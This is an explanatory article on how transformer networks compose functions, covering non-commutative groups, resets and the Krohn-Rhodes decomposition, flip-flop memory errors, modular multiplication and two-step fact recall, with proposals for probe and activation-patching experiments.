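Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. It is also unclear why networks learn some representations more often than others. Marchetti and colleagues derive a preference for representations with smaller matrices, whereas Wu and colleagues find that the size of the smallest suitable set of vectors better predicts which representations networks learn more often. Two representations of the five-object group both use 4 × 4 matrices, but one needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100, and networks more often learn the one that needs fewer. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, still cite the original dispute as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned.

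### When the order of the steps matters

A natural response is to use operators that don't commute. The smallest such group is D3, the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. Rotating the triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it and then rotating it, so adding up the operators no longer works.

The first task in an informal experiment used a chain of variables, each of which copied or negated another. A transformer learned it quickly by counting the minus signs, which takes only one layer. In the next task, eight-layer transformers had to compose six elements of D3. One network trained on the final answer alone until it was fully accurate, then on predicting every token. The logit lens showed its intermediate results appearing roughly one after another between layers 1 and 5. A second network, which predicted every token from the start,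 also learned the task, but the logit lens showed no intermediate results above chance before the final position, and the answer began to appear at layer 3.

The researcher also set activations to zero at the last layer where a one-at-a-time method could still use them. This destroyed the first network's accuracy but not the second's. The two networks were the same size and were trained on the same bijections, but only the first needed the intermediate results. The one-at-a-time solution was also hard to obtain, and it appeared in some training runs but not others.

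The researcher concluded that the second network had memorized a table of 6⁶ = 46,656 entries. That is possible, but combining six elements in pairs takes three rounds, so an answer at layer 3 would also fit the associative algorithm.

Li and colleagues describe another shortcut for D3. A reflection reverses the direction of the rotations that follow it, so a network can compose a sequence by counting the reflections before each rotation, then adding 1 for each rotation after an even number of reflections and subtracting 1 for each rotation after an odd number. The total modulo 3 and the parity of the number of reflections determine the result. For "rotate, reflect, rotate", the two rotations cancel and one reflection remains. The network can compute both the total and the parity in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is.

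No comparable method is known for permutations of five objects, although combining them in pairs still works, as it does for D3. Marchetti and colleagues cite earlier work showing that transformers with a fixed number of layers can handle solvable groups, which are built up from commutative parts. That result covers D3 but not the group of all permutations of five objects, which is not solvable.

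Arbitrary lookup tables remove most of these regularities. When f and g are arbitrary tables, a network can't rely on a running total and has no simple rule for reordering the operators. It can still memorize short combinations or learn to combine operators in general, and many-to-one tables add further shortcuts because they map different inputs to the same output. A large library of arbitrary bijections is better than a small non-commutative group for ruling out algebraic shortcuts, but the group is easier for a network to learn.

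### Direct answers in pretrained language models

Large language models don't always compute intermediate results either. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* tested models on 18 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, or finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. Each prompt contained ten example inputs with their final answers but didn't name the two steps.

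The main analysis covers Llama 3 (3B) on prompts where the model answered both single steps and the combination correctly. It excludes six tasks with fewer than ten such prompts, leaving 12 tasks. On 82% of prompts, the highest reciprocal rank of an intermediate result in the logit lens was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either clearly visible or barely visible. In four other models, the figure ranged from 77% to 85%.

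How often the intermediate result appeared varied greatly between tasks. The antonym appeared on nearly every prompt of the Spanish task, while the director almost never appeared before the year of birth. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result appeared, with an r² of 0.22 across tasks.

A better predictor was how directly the model's token vectors linked x to the final answer. For each task, the paper looked for a single vector that could be added to the input's embedding to approximate the output layer's vector for the answer. The better this worked, the less often the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65, with an average of 0.66 across five models). The relationship was weaker with a different decoding method (r² = 0.30). Since this is a correlation over a dozen tasks, it doesn't show that the geometry of the token vectors causes the model to compute the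 answer directly.

Invertibility doesn't explain the pattern. The tasks that combine adding 10 with doubling and adding 100 with doubling both use only invertible functions, yet they showed different traces.

These arithmetic tasks also have a second possible intermediate result. For 699, the model can add 10 to get 709 and double it to get 1,418, or it can double first to get 1,398 and then add 20. The paper therefore looked for both. An invertible last function always allows such a reversal:

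$$g\circ f = (g\circ f\circ g^{-1})\circ g$$

On "4 F G", the network could apply g first, which gives 0, and then use a new table that sends 0 to 2. For arithmetic, the new function is as simple as adding 20, but for arbitrary shuffles it is another arbitrary table. When the many-to-one h comes last, reversing the order can fail. Since h sends both 0 and 1 to 0, no later function could then give the correct answers to "0 F H" and "1 F H", which are 0 and 1.

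Another experiment in the paper swapped activations between tasks that share their first step, such as antonyms in German and antonyms in Spanish. On prompts with a clear trace, the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, but the score of the Spanish translation of the donor's antonym rose by only 0.20. This suggests that the activation carried the donor's antonym, but that much of the effect was damage to the original answer. The effects were generally smaller on prompts without a trace. Some of those prompts may involve an intermediate result that the lens did not detect because of relabelling.

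### How to recognize each route

The routes leave different signs, although none of these is conclusive alone:

| Route | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| One function at a time | f(x) is readable before the answer, and the remaining functions act on a swapped-in value |
| Operators combined first | An activation represents g∘f and works with any starting token |
| Repeated pairing | The length of chain that a probe can decode doubles with each layer, and some intermediate results are missing |
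| Parity first | Parity is readable several layers before the answer, and many wrong answers have the right parity |
| Running total | Reordering the operators hardly changes the later activations |
| Memorized combinations | Accuracy is poor on pairs of operators withheld from training |

With bijections, a probe may be reading f(x) from a site that holds only the answer. For the first route, a trace of f(x) is therefore more convincing if it appears in an earlier layer than the answer, or at the position of F in "4 F G".

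Invertible functions also make it possible to build a direct test for combined operators. The researcher adds an operator K whose function k makes "R K" equivalent to "F G":

$$k = g\circ f\circ r^{-1}$$

This function maps 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 to 0, 1, 3, 6, 4, 2, 5 and 7, respectively. Starting from 4, R gives 5 and K then gives the answer, 2. F and G reach the same answer through 1 instead of 5. The construction works for any f and g, as long as r is invertible.

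The recipient is "F G 4", with the starting token last. The researcher replaces the activation at the second operator with the one from "R K 4" or "R G 4" and leaves the first operator in place:

| Donor | Operators already combined at this site | Functions applied one at a time later | Site not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| "R K 4" | 2 | k(f(4)) = 1 | 2 |
| "R G 4" | g(r(4)) = 3 | g(f(4)) = 2 | 2 |

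Each route would give a different pair of answers. But the answers would be the same whether the second position held the combined function or separate copies of both operators. To distinguish these two cases, the researcher can compare the activations for "F G" and "R K". If the network has combined the operators, these activations should be much more alike than those for "F G" and "R G", even though the latter pair shares the operator G.

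## Computations that invertible functions leave untested

When every function in a chain is a bijection, the starting token always affects the answer, however long the chain is. A network can therefore solve the task without discarding or overwriting values, treating several tokens as one category, or ignoring early parts of the prompt that no longer affect the answer. Ordinary programs often do these things, for example when they set a variable to zero and overwrite its previous value.

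On bijective tasks, a network that computes step by step can discard how it reached a value, such as whether 1 came from "4 F" or "0 R". But the same sequence of operators never maps two different values to the same value.

### Resets

A reset is a function that sends every token to the same token. Let the operator token Z name the function z, with z(x) = 0 for every x. In "4 F Z G", the values are 4, 1, 0 and 6. The answer is 6 for any starting token and any first operator, so with F, R, G, H and Z in the library, 40 different prompts of the form "x ? Z G" have this answer. A network only needs to look up g(0) to answer them. It doesn't need to compute f(4) = 1 for "4 F Z G", so a researcher who can't find that computation inside the network has nothing to explain.

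With a reset z, z∘f = z∘r even though f and r are different functions. A bijection p cannot hide an earlier step in this way, because if p∘f = p∘r, applying the inverse of p to both sides gives f = r.

Several many-to-one functions can also combine into a reset, as in "H H" or in multiplying by 10 and then by 5 in Liang and Pan's arithmetic task.

Resets also limit how much of a long prompt affects the answer, which depends only on the value produced by the last reset and the operators after it. If each operator independently has a one-in-five chance of being a reset, about 89% of ten-step prompts contain at least one. In a very long chain, an average of only four operators follow the last reset.

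### Permutation parts and reset parts

Automata theory describes function composition as a machine with a finite number of states. The running value is the state, and each operator moves the machine to a new state:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after step t, $\sigma_t$ is the operator at that step, and δ is the full set of function tables. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use this description in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* to study which machines a transformer can simulate. If all the operators are invertible, their compositions form a permutation group.

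The Krohn-Rhodes theorem, from the 1960s, establishes that two kinds of simpler machines are enough to build any finite-state machine. In the first kind, every input permutes the states, and in the second, every input either leaves the state unchanged or resets it. The machines form a sequence in which each can use the original input and the states of earlier machines, but not the states of later ones.

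A counter with a reset button is a simple example. Take a library with only R, which adds 1 modulo 8, and Z, which sends every value to 0. One part counts every R and ignores Z. The other is a memory that copies the counter's current value whenever Z appears. The running value is the difference between them, modulo 8:

| | Start | R | R | Z | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running value | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
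| Counter | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Counter minus memory | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The counter is a permutation part. The memory is a reset part, which three one-bit memories side by side could provide. Together, the counter and memory have 64 possible states instead of the original 8, an increase that is common in these constructions. Without Z, the memory would never change, and the counter alone would be enough. Bijective libraries in general need only permutation parts, so a network trained on one can reach perfect accuracy without learning to use a reset memory.

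### How transformers simulate the two parts

Liu and colleagues show that one layer can handle either part, though the two use attention differently. For a counter, attention spreads evenly over the prompt to add up the inputs, and the MLP layer takes the remainder. For a memory, attention concentrates on the position of the most recent reset.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine on a prompt of length T with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. For many machines, the number of layers doesn't need to grow. If a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is true, the exceptions are machines whose permutation parts include a group that is not solvable, such as the group of all permutations of five objects. Resets never make the number of layers grow. A bijective library can therefore require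 more layers than a many-to-one library, even though it tests only permutations.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. This shows that training can find a solution, but not that it does so reliably. The researchers describe it as unstable.

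One of the researchers' machines moves along a row of cells with the inputs "left if possible" and "right if possible". A step left sends both cell 0 and cell 1 to cell 0, so it isn't invertible. On a row of eight cells, seven consecutive steps left always end at cell 0, so they act as a reset. The researchers prove that two layers are enough for a row of any length, with a construction that finds the most recent visit to either end. In a trained network, they found attention heads that focused on only those visits. They describe this as a preliminary look at a few attention patterns and don't claim that trained networks generally follow the constructions in their proofs.

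The counters were accurate on familiar sequences but less accurate on unfamiliar ones. In the parity task, the input 1 flips a bit and the input 0 leaves it alone. The researchers trained on sequences in which half of the inputs were 1, and accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from half. They suggest that the network adds up the 1s and then judges whether the total is odd, which it can't do reliably for totals it has rarely seen. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy. Both functions in the parity task are bijections, so a library of bijections can expose this weakness.

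### Errors in remembering one bit

There are only four functions on two tokens, 0 and 1: leaving the token unchanged, switching it, resetting it to 0, and resetting it to 1. Parity uses the first two, while the flip-flop, the simplest memory, uses the first and the two resets. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies the flip-flop.

Their sequences consist of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" leaves the memory unchanged, and "read" must be followed by the most recently written bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the correct answer is 0. The training sequences had 512 symbols, and about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The researchers then tested the networks on sparse sequences with 98% "ignore" instructions and on dense sequences with 10%.

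The transformers seemed to learn the task perfectly on familiar sequences but made occasional errors on both kinds of unfamiliar ones. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data scored 100% in all 100 runs. Two transformer layers are enough to represent a perfect solution, so the transformers' errors weren't due to a lack of capacity.

One likely cause is that attention becomes diluted. Suppose the position of the last write has an attention score 5 points higher than each of the other T − 1 positions. The softmax then gives it a weight of

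$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + T - 1}$$

which is 60% for 100 positions but only 23% for 500. Forcing the network to concentrate its attention reduced the errors by up to an order of magnitude without eliminating them. Some networks then concentrated on the wrong write instead.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with many different settings. Including the rare kinds of sequence in the training data was the only remedy that came close to working fully, and even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. Language models with around ten billion parameters, tested in 2023, made similar rare errors on flip-flop tasks written in ordinary language.

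A bijective library can't reveal these errors, because it never requires a network to find the latest write and ignore everything before it.

### Testing whether a network has overwritten a value

Activation patching can directly test for overwriting by using silent swaps, which should not change the answer and which researchers normally leave out. In "4 F Z G", replacing the activation at F with the one from "5 F Z G" changes the intermediate result from 1 to 6, but the answer should stay at 6 because Z then overwrites that result. If the answer changes, the value from before Z is still influencing the output.

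The same swap on "4 F G" should still change the answer from 2 to 5, which would show that the site affects the output. If both swaps turn out this way, the network uses the value only when the answer depends on it.

A probe may still find the 1 after Z. The swaps show only that the 1 has no effect on the answer, not that the network has erased it.

### Multiplication with non-invertible numbers

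Unlike resets, most many-to-one functions keep part of the information in their input. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* looks at how a network might handle this partial loss when it multiplies two numbers modulo 165.

Since 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, each number can be represented by its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 11. Multiplying by 3 sets the first remainder to 0 and permutes the possible values of each of the other two. Likewise, every multiplier either permutes the values of each remainder or resets it to 0, so this task is a case of the Krohn-Rhodes theorem. Of the 165 numbers, 80 are invertible and 85 are not.

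The paper sorts the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication is invertible again. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers that share only the factor 3 with the modulus are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 acts as the identity in this class. Since 3 × 12 = 36 leaves a remainder of 6, 3 and 12 are inverses within the class. Multiplying by 3 turns the invertible numbers 4 and 14 both into 12, but it gives a different result for each number in the class.

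In the proposed mechanism, the network first identifies the class of the product, then uses the inverses in that class to score each candidate answer. This scoring step extends the representation-based account of group multiplication, which requires an inverse for every candidate.

Several measurements fit this account:

- **Embeddings:** In the five largest classes, a few frequencies explain at least 94% of the variation in the token vectors. For the invertible numbers, 8 of 79 frequencies explain 97%.
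- **Attention:** One head's attention pattern follows the boundaries between classes, and the other three show finer patterns within them. The class boundaries remain visible in other training runs and with the moduli 143 and 154.
- **Output scores:** Scores calculated from the proposed mechanism explain between 71% and 99% of the variation in the network's actual scores, depending on the class of the product.

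The best fit, 99%, comes from a class with only two members, 55 and 110, so there is little to explain. The worst fit, 71%, comes from products of two invertible numbers, the case that the older account of groups already covered. It therefore does not show that non-invertible numbers are especially hard to explain.

The paper describes its evidence as only correlational. It includes no experiments that swap or remove activations, and it leaves a full account of the multiplication in the MLP layer to future work. A second network without attention learned the task equally well and generalized faster, so the first stage doesn't have to happen in attention.

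The account also doesn't cover modulus 50, which Liang and Pan used in their main experiments, because the account requires a modulus with no repeated prime factor and 50 is 2 × 5 × 5. The numbers whose greatest common divisor with 50 is 5 are 5, 15, 35 and 45, but 5 × 5 = 25 is not one of them, so they have no inverses among themselves.

### Many-to-one relations in language

Most facts that people ask language models about involve many-to-one relations. Many people share a country of birth, for example, and many film directors share a birth year. A few relations, such as country to capital, are nearly invertible.

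The two-step tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* differ in whether the answer identifies the linking entity. One task goes from a landmark to its country and then to the capital. Many landmarks share a country, but the answer "Baghdad" still identifies the country as Iraq. Another goes from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth. For *Cape Fear*, the answer is 1942, the year Martin Scorsese was born. Werner Herzog was born in the same year, so the answer does not identify the director, and replacing Scorsese with Herzog would not change it.

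In the study, the director was less visible than the antonym was in the task of translating a word's antonym into Spanish. This would be expected if merging makes linking entities harder to detect, because translation is closer to invertible. But the tasks also differ in subject matter and in how directly the model's token vectors link the input to the answer. The study doesn't vary merging by itself, so it can't show how much merging contributes. The experiments by Ye and colleagues can't either, because all of their relations were many-to-one.

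Many-to-one relations also make answers easier to guess. If another Iraqi landmark appears among the ten examples in the prompt, the model can copy "Baghdad" without mapping the landmark in the question to Iraq. The researchers prevented this by leaving out examples that share a linking entity or an answer with the question. They also removed landmarks in their country's capital, because the location alone would give the answer. Neither measure stops a model from guessing a common answer.

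Another problem arises when the linking entity and the answer have the same name. For example, Toyota makes the Alphard and has its headquarters in the city of Toyota. The logit lens can't distinguish the company from the city, so the researchers excluded such cases from their analysis of the model's activations.

A researcher could isolate the effect of merging by training networks from scratch on two versions of a set of invented facts. Both versions would have the same entities and first relation, but the second relation would be a permutation in one and many-to-one in the other. It would be easier to test an existing language model on only one landmark per country, but the model would still have learned about the other landmarks during training.

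### Adding many-to-one functions to a bijective library

A bijective library is still useful as a control. Researchers can also train networks on libraries in which functions of known image size replace some of the bijections. The alphabet and the number of operators should stay the same.

On eight tokens, these functions cover a useful range:

| Function | Different outputs | Information left, out of 3 bits | Silent swaps before it |
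|---|---|---|---|
| f, a bijection | 8 | 3 | 0% |
| One step left, stopping at 0 | 7 | 2.75 | 4% |
| Halving and rounding down | 4 | 2 | 14% |
| h | 4 | 1.75 | 25% |
| z, a reset | 1 | 0 | 100% |

It is worth reporting the share of silent swaps as well as the image size.

Results should be reported separately for each function, because an average over the library would mix prompts on which the network must keep the intermediate result with prompts on which it can ignore it. For each group of prompts, the researcher would report accuracy, the best score possible from the operators alone, and the results of probes, the lens and swaps. Swaps that should change the answer also need to be scored separately from swaps that should not.

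The position of resets matters too. The flip-flop experiments suggest testing prompts in which the last reset is much further back than usual, as well as prompts with many resets close together. These tests need to be large because the errors can be rare. If a network makes one error in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no errors. With 30,000 prompts, that chance falls to about 5%.
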